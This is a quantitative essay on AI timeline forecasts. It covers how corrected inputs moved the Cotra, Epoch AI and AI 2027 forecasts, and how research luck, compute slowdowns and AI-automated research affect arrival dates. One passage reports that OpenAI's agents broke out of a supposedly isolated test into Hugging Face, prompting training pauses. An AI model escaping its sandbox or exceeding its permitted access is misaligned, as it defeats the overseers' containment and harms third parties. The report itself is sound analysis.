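### What has moved the forecasts

These forecasts have changed by years at a time, mostly because forecasters corrected an input or rebuilt part of a model. The largest known error is Cotra's, whose conclusion was about twenty years too late according to Astral Codex Ten. This was mainly because she put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. Over the five years to 2025, that difference compounds to a factor of 65.

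In the threshold example, the same error changed the date by only two and a half years. It matters far more in a forecast that covers decades, because spending on training can't outgrow the world economy forever, and more of the growth in effective compute must then come from better algorithms. If growth in compute has slowed to 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, each further order of magnitude of effective compute takes 4.3 years with algorithms improving by 30% a year, and 1.7 years with algorithms improving by 200%. Over five orders of magnitude, the difference is 13 years.

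Cotra's error seems to have come mainly from not knowing how fast the field was already progressing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found a roughly threefold yearly gain using models from 2012 to 2023, and much of that period was over when Cotra wrote. She could instead have been right about the average pace while researchers had an exceptionally lucky five years, and the size of the error alone doesn't rule this out. If progress came from small gains like those in the earlier example, a surplus that large would be more than seven standard deviations from what she expected. If it came from rare hundredfold discoveries, there would be a 25% chance of at least one in five years, and a single one would supply most of the progress that followed.

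A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests another explanation, that social pressure may have largely settled the answer beforehand. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, some other input might have shifted to keep the conclusion respectable. The commenter doesn't claim to know whether this happened and doesn't accuse her of deliberate deception. But the possibility is a reason to be careful with any simulation whose inputs are largely judgement, because a bias shared by all the inputs would not show up in the spread between runs.

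Compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson assumed in his model. AI Futures Project reports that with updated inputs, the model's median forecast moves from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach also depends heavily on a few inputs. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its range for the yearly growth of spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, because it decided to follow the trend in all significant training runs rather than only the largest. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* quotes a median of 2033 for this model, four years later than the one on Epoch AI's page, probably because the inputs were revised. It also found the dates fairly sensitive to two quantities that Epoch AI estimated by polling its staff. One is how much text an AI must produce before a judge can identify it, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The other is how many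 times slower a human judge is than a perfect reasoner, with a middle estimate of 53.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of Epoch AI's inputs with predictions from a forecasting tournament. It found that the growth of spending made the most difference to the dates, closely followed by the rate of algorithmic progress. The rerun experiment holds spending fixed, so the disagreement over spending growth has nothing to do with research luck.

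In May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* was published, Lifland moved the median of its time-horizon model from August 2027 to February 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic explain that 13 of the 18 months came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in research. The original model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely.

The AI Futures Model then moved the date by another few years. With median inputs, the older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth in time horizons accelerated and September 2028 if it didn't, while the new one predicts December 2031. AI Futures Project says that modelling changes affected its views more than new evidence did, and divides up the five-year difference from January 2027 as follows:

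| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | About 1 year |
| New parameter estimates | About 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the last item comes from watching AI systems, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old median inputs predicted. So little of the change could be a response to good or bad luck in research. Half of the first item's second component, a less optimistic view of how much early AI speeds up research, came from a bug in the old code. Five years is more than ten times the standard deviation that luck produces in the threshold example with many small gains. (A correction in January 2026 moved the new model's dates back slightly.)

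### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* models. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data, and thought this one had neither. In titotal's view, the model gave too much weight to accelerating time horizons, and when run backwards it fitted the past badly, both for the horizons and for how much AI had sped up research. Titotal also objected that many other curves fit the same few data points but lead to very different futures.

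The project accepted some of this. It paid titotal $500 and fixed a bug that had caused much of the poor fit to the past, which moved the median by nine months. In total, corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the project's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project also agreed that many curves fit the data, but argued that intuition alone is worse than a flawed model, and that people deciding whether to start law school need some estimate of the date anyway.

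It now describes its original 45% for acceleration as too low. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and doubling at a steady rate never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that growth in horizons must eventually accelerate, but it is weaker evidence that the acceleration will begin before AI can fully automate coding, which the forecast depends on.

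Neither side says much about luck, but it strengthens titotal's point about curves. If doublings come at random intervals, a lucky stretch can look like acceleration. METR's first report found that horizons had doubled every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. If doublings followed a Poisson process with an average gap of 7 months, which allows generously for luck, the chance of at least four in the 14 months to March 2025 would be 14%. The faster pace could easily have been luck. But by the end of 2025 it had lasted two years, producing about seven doublings when the old pace predicted 3.4. Luck alone would produce that many only about 6% of the time. A lasting change of pace is now the more likely explanation, though it could as easily be a single step up as the start of continuing acceleration.

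### How much of a wide forecast could be luck

With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Model gives a 90th percentile of 2062. He then adjusts the output by hand, mostly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. AI Futures Project gives his final figures as 2027.5 for the 10th percentile, 2032.5 for the median and 2085 for the 90th. Measured from the end of 2025, these are waits of 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years, so the wait at the 90th percentile is about 39 times the wait at the 10th.

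The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that everyone should have a distribution about this wide. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years. He says well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, and his most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028. But he gives only a 27% chance of reaching it by then, and his 80% range is 1 to about 25 years.

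The ratio of the 90th percentile of the wait to the 10th roughly compares the spread of these forecasts with the spread that luck produces when every parameter is known.

| Source of the spread | 80% range of the wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, many small gains | 4.7 to 5.8 years | 1.2 |
| Luck, rare hundredfold discoveries | 3.1 to 9.2 years | 3 |
| Luck, one missing discovery and nothing else | 0.9 to 21 years | 22 |
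| Kokotajlo | 1 to 25 years | 25 |
| Ord | 3 to 100 years | 33 |
| Lifland | 1.5 to 59 years | 39 |

The discovery in the third row has an average wait of nine years, but the ratio would be 22 for any average. The ratio is lower if transformative AI also needs more compute, because then no run can finish early.

If luck and ignorance are independent and each gives a roughly bell-shaped spread on a logarithmic scale, the squares of the logarithms of their ratios add up, so we can calculate how wide Lifland's forecast would be without luck. Removing luck would leave his ratio at 39 if that luck came from many small gains, and reduce it to 33 if it came from hundredfold discoveries. Luck would account for most of the width only if it came from a single missing discovery, and removing it would then leave a ratio of about 7.

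A wide range of forecast arrival dates isn't evidence that research depends heavily on luck. Epoch AI acknowledges that models which extrapolate trends can overstate the chance of very long timelines, so some of the width may come from the choice of model.

The disagreement Ord cites is even more direct evidence of ignorance. In early 2025, Dario Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The milestones differ somewhat, but both men are forecasting the same future, including its luck. If they knew the same facts and reasoned correctly from them, they would have the same probability distribution, however much luck was involved, so the gap between their central dates comes from their different beliefs about AI.

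In principle, evidence can reduce that kind of uncertainty, but Forethought's essay warns planners not to wait, because the uncertainty probably won't go away until transformative AI arrives. That seems right for uncertainty about the threshold, because years of measurement can show how fast effective compute is growing without showing how much of it transformative AI needs.

### What leaving luck out does

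A model that leaves out luck usually gets the median arrival time about right. In the threshold example, when progress comes from many small gains, the median stays close to the smooth calculation's 5.2 years. Very large discoveries can shift it, however. With rare hundredfold discoveries the median is 6.2 years, so a smooth model would be a year too early.

The effect on the late tail can be much larger. If the version with many small gains also includes a one-in-four chance that transformative AI needs a missing discovery, with an average wait of nine years, the median moves by about a month. The 90th percentile moves from 5.8 to 8.2 years, the 95th becomes 14.5 years and the 99th becomes 29. A forecast that reports only the median would barely show this change, but anyone planning for the slowest 5% of outcomes would need a different plan.

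Kokotajlo's proposal to give new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope would add another kind of luck to the models. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of a one-time discovery that permanently raises algorithmic growth from 0.5 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year. With 6 orders of magnitude to go, 59% of runs don't make the discovery in time and take 5.2 years, while the luckiest take 3.6. The standard deviation is about 0.5 years. Doubling the distance to 12 orders of magnitude more than doubles the standard deviation, to 1.1 years. With yearly shocks, the same doubling would raise it by a factor of only 1.4. The change in slope lasts, so its effect accumulates like that of a parameter drawn at the start. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a fan of smooth curves represents only ignorance, since lucky discoveries of this kind would produce a similar fan.

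Ignoring ordinary research luck makes little difference to a wide forecast. If an 80% range is twenty years wide and roughly symmetrical, adding luck with a standard deviation of two years widens it by about eight months. The same luck would widen a two-year range to five and a half years. Luck from many small gains would add only about four months to the two-year range, so the overconfidence of a narrow forecast depends on how large the remaining ideas are.

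In February 2025 Amodei said that AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Suppose he was right about the threshold and expected AI to cross it in two years at the growth rates of the threshold example. Even if researchers had no further ideas, growth in compute alone would reach the threshold in three and a half years, well before 2030. He could therefore remain confident in 2030 however bad researchers' luck was with replaceable ideas. But if there is a one-in-four chance that crossing the threshold also requires a discovery with an average wait of nine years, the chance of missing 2030 is about 15%.

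## When compute slows or AI does the research

In the threshold example, bad luck in research can delay transformative AI by at most four years, because growth in compute alone would reach the threshold in 9.2 years. That limit disappears if compute stops growing. The limit also matters less if AI systems take over the research, because better software then speeds up further software improvements, and progress can be faster than growth in the supply of chips.

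### Without compute growth

Suppose the largest training run never gets any bigger, while better algorithms still add 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Covering 6 orders then takes 12 years instead of 5.2. In the formula for the standard deviation of the arrival date, the growth rate is raised to the power 1.5, so the spread increases by a factor of

(1.15 / 0.5)^1.5 ≈ 3.5

With ten small gains a year, the standard deviation of the arrival date rises from 0.44 years to about 1.5 years. In the middle 80% of reruns, transformative AI arrives between 10 and 14 years from now.

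If all progress comes from hundredfold discoveries that arrive every four years on average, every run needs three of them. When compute was also growing, it could make up for a late discovery. The middle 800 runs now take about 4 to 21 years, compared with 3 to 9 before, and the standard deviation is 6.9 years.

Permanently losing a single idea would also cause a longer delay. Losing an idea that gives a tenfold gain would delay transformative AI by two years instead of ten months, and losing one as large as the Transformer's 352-fold gain would delay it by five years instead of 2.2. If researchers stopped finding ideas altogether, transformative AI would never arrive.

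When compute slows, a required discovery with an average wait of nine years delays transformative AI by 2.4 years on average instead of 5, because researchers have longer to find it. This assumes they would find it just as quickly without bigger computers.

Compute is more likely to grow for a while and then stall. If it grows normally for two more years and then stops, transformative AI arrives in 9.4 years, with a standard deviation of 1.4 years in the case of many small gains. That spread is nearly as wide as if compute had stopped today, because a run that falls behind during the two years of growth has to catch up at the slower rate that follows.

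All these figures assume that ideas keep coming at the old pace, which is optimistic. If 0.2 of the 0.5 orders of magnitude a year comes only from older methods' lead widening at larger scale, that part disappears when scale stops increasing. The wait is then 20 years, with a standard deviation of 2.6 years if the remaining 0.3 comes from six small gains a year.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this dependence, in which training compute limits how much algorithms can improve capability. Once algorithms reach that limit, more good ideas don't raise capability. Research luck would then hardly matter, since lucky and unlucky runs would reach the same level.

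### If compute also buys ideas

The threshold model treats compute and algorithms as separate sources of growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that developers need compute to find better algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments. A slowdown in compute then slows algorithmic progress too.

Their argument starts from METR's time horizons, which had grown at a steady exponential rate from 2019 to 2025 while compute did the same. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to an equation from the economics of growth:

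growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. (In this section λ and β have nothing to do with the discovery rate and the scaling law that used those letters earlier.) More experiments speed up progress, while higher efficiency slows it down because the easy ideas have gone. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if the two effects cancel, which requires

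growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If training and experiments each keep their share of total compute, it follows that

growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where s measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons.

This conclusion holds only if s is constant, which the researchers tested on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the scale differs, so if s is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for how well each model divided its compute between size and data. They estimate that ten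 times more compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer.

They don't consider this decisive. There are only two families, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten somewhat at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, 2033 is the year an AI system first succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. An 80% success rate on those tasks comes seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer for more distant milestones, because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer still, and even a 50% success rate on week-long tasks comes seven years late instead of two.

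Some later evidence counts against the forecast. Training compute barely grew in 2025. Whitfill and colleagues quote a value of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which implies that flat training compute should have cut the growth of time horizons by about half, but the horizons grew faster than before. However, OpenAI was probably still expanding its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of its research compute in 2024.

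METR estimates that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which also puts a month of working time at most about three and a half doublings away. At either of METR's doubling rates, a model would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2027 or early 2028, about when the slowdown is due to begin. The slowdown would then barely delay this milestone, though it could still delay the harder ones.

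The model also excludes by assumption the case in which AI does the research, because it does not include labour. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If their number keeps growing while compute growth halves, the growth of time horizons falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Money, chips and permission

If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the arrival date depends much less on who has which idea than on events that change how much compute developers have. Under their rule, algorithmic progress rises and falls with compute growth, so in the threshold example, halving compute growth doubles the wait from 5.2 to 10.4 years. If investors, chip factories and power companies are equally likely to deliver the fast growth or the slow, the standard deviation of the date is 2.6 years, six times the standard deviation due to luck with many small gains.

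The thousand reruns exclude all of this, so a forecaster who has shown that research luck shifts the arrival date by five months still has to account for the chance that the supply of money or chips changes.

Opposition from residents is already reducing the supply of compute a little. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had abandoned projects worth $85 billion over three years.

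Accidents can have a similar effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models until it had additional safeguards. In another rerun, the agents might have failed to get out, and training would have continued.

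Such pauses are too short to move the arrival date much. If only one company stops, its rivals are at most a few months behind. Even an industry-wide pause might delay arrival by less than its own length. If companies trained no large models for six months but kept buying chips and testing ideas, the first runs after the pause would use bigger clusters and better methods. Those runs would make up most of the delay at once, as happens when researchers find an idea late. A pause that also stopped experiments and new data centres would delay arrival by the full six months. The larger risk to a forecast is that an accident leads to lasting limits on training, which would amount to the stalled compute described above.

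### A lucky jump when people do the research

AI systems already do a growing share of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's estimate that AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with people giving only broad oversight, up from 1% in March. To see how this changes the role of luck, replace experimental compute in the earlier equation with research effort of every kind:

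d ln A / dt = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency A, and R is research effort. λ is normally below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling the effort usually less than doubles progress. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

Suppose first that people do the research. Their number grows for reasons unrelated to A, just fast enough to keep efficiency rising by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Let β be 0.5. In one run, an unusual stroke of luck then raises efficiency tenfold.

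The lucky run has used up ideas that the others still have ahead of them, so its next improvements come about three times more slowly (10^0.5 is 3.2). Its lead shrinks:

| Time since the jump | Lead over an ordinary run |
|---|---|
| At once | 10× |
| 1 year | 4.9× |
| 3 years | 1.9× |
| 5 years | 1.3× |

At the growth rates of the original example, a lead of 1.3 times brings transformative AI forward by about one month. In the simple threshold model, where the lead never fades, it would bring the date forward by ten months.

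With no growth in compute, the same effect shrinks the spread from many small gains, cutting the standard deviation of the arrival date from about 1.5 years to 0.4. So luck can have little effect on the date even without growing compute, as long as research effort keeps growing and luck today leaves fewer easy ideas for tomorrow. A discovery that opens up a new line of research may instead leave more easy ideas, as the Transformer arguably did.

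If research effort stopped growing too, progress would slow sharply. With the same β, the first tenfold gain would take 3.8 years, the second another 12 and the third another 38. The 12-year wait if only compute stopped growing therefore depends on research effort continuing to grow, which companies may not pay for if their models have stopped getting bigger.

### A lucky jump when AI does the research

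When AI systems supply the effort, R depends on A. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

d ln A / dt = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is smaller than β, a lucky lead still fades, though more slowly than before. If λ is larger, growth speeds up as efficiency rises, and the lead widens.

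This example assumes that λ is 0.75, β is 0.5, and AI takes over research today at the current human pace of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. A run that starts with a tenfold jump initially improves 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one (10^0.25 is 1.8). Its lead grows from 10 times to 45 times after a year and to about 360 times after eighteen months.

Measured in time, however, the lead stays constant. The ordinary run reaches the tenfold mark on its own after about a year and a half, then repeats the lucky run's progress with that same delay. The lucky run covers the 6 orders of magnitude in 1.8 years and the ordinary run in 3.4. If efficiency had kept growing at a constant 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the same jump would have brought the date forward by two years.

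Luck also matters less the later it comes. A tenfold jump saves about six months in a run that has already improved a hundredfold, but only about eight weeks in one that has improved ten-thousandfold.

### How strong the feedback is

The ratio λ/β is called the return to research. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would accelerate whenever the ratio was above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses estimates of this ratio to argue that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns.

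The estimates are weak. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the return for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges fall on both sides of 1, and they warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Chan and colleagues give the central values as 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if the return stayed that high after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

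People still do much of the work in AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough today for progress to accelerate by itself. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. The feedback is strong enough if the product is above 1.

The calculation assumes a return to research of 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to link efficiency to capability. Together, these imply that each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by 15%.

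To see whether it does, they compare two Claude models 16 points apart. When Anthropic released the earlier one, in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, too little for progress to accelerate by itself. The researchers think four times is very likely an overestimate, though they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

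The conclusion depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. One measure of the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort triples each year, the report's earlier estimates imply the following returns.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Return to research | Feedback at 9% a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill, first-pass correction | 1.13× | 0.1 | 0.06 |
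| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5× | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5× | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Anson Ho of Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2.1 | 1.2 |

If Anson Ho's best guess is right, the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. But if the engineers are only twice as productive, the strength of the feedback falls to 0.6 even with his figure. The evidence therefore favours Cunningham and colleagues' view that the feedback can't yet sustain itself, but not by a wide margin.

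Scale-dependent algorithms are a reason to prefer the lower estimates. When AI improves software on a fixed stock of chips, old methods no longer gain from growing compute, so progress has to come from new ideas. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho says that existing estimates credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. He now thinks runaway software progress is less likely than he used to, and he puts the chance of software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%.

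Forethought points out that scale dependence could also support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, past research at smaller scales gives little evidence of how many ideas remain to be found at today's scale. AI systems limited to a fixed amount of compute might also look for methods that suit that amount, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest people would have done.

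Experiments may be a tighter limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra research labour can replace experimental compute. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that runaway progress through software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already extrapolate from small experiments, and AI might get better at it.

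AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand. Total efficiency only roughly doubles, because the other step needs as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a burst of acceleration that ends when the step AI hasn't improved uses most of the compute. They also cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while human experts kept finding more.

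Even feedback too weak to sustain itself makes a lucky lead last longer. In the example above, human researchers' lucky tenfold lead shrank to 1.3 times after five years. With feedback at the strength Cunningham and colleagues calculate, it would shrink only to about 2.2 times, which would bring transformative AI forward by three or four months instead of one.

### Wider paths, closer dates

Strong feedback makes reruns differ more along the way but brings their arrival dates closer together. The table compares three cases, each with 6 orders of magnitude to go. In the third case, AI does all the research from today, with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5.

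| Case | Average wait, small gains | Middle 800 runs, small gains | Middle 800 runs, hundredfold discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows, no feedback | 5.2 years | 4.7 to 5.8 years | 3.1 to 9.2 years |
| Compute fixed, no feedback | 12 years | 10 to 14 years | 4 to 21 years |
| Compute fixed, AI does the research | 3.5 years | 2.7 to 4.3 years | 1.6 to 11 years |

With small gains, the standard deviation in the last case is about 0.6 years, well under half of what it is with fixed compute and no feedback. But around the time the fastest tenth of runs cross the threshold, after 2.7 years, their software is a million times as efficient as today's, while a run that will finish in 4.3 years has typically improved only about twentyfold. Luck can therefore make two runs look very different at that point even though one is only about a year and a half behind the other.

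Feedback brings the possible dates closer together in years but spreads them out relative to the average wait. The standard deviation is 17% of the average wait with feedback and 13% without it. With hundredfold discoveries, the first accounts for 90% of the variance because it takes four years on average, while the second takes about fifteen months and the third about five months. If AI will soon do the research, luck matters far more in the next few years than it will later.

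The smooth equation becomes unrealistic near the end, where it covers the last two orders of magnitude in under three months, less time than many training runs now take. Ord (2026) proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time for one round of improvement, shrinks towards zero fast enough.

He cites an old example in which AI speeds up the development of faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first ten would take five and a quarter years. Such a minimum slows every run by a similar amount, so it postpones the arrival dates without spreading them much further apart.

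The supply of chips would also limit automated research, because the AI researchers would run on them. In the example with λ at 0.75, halving the number of chips available for AI researchers makes every stage take 1.7 times as long. The average wait rises from 3.5 years to 5.8, and the standard deviation from 0.6 to 1.0. A shortage of chips or electricity could therefore delay transformative AI by more than two years, even if nobody needed a larger training run.
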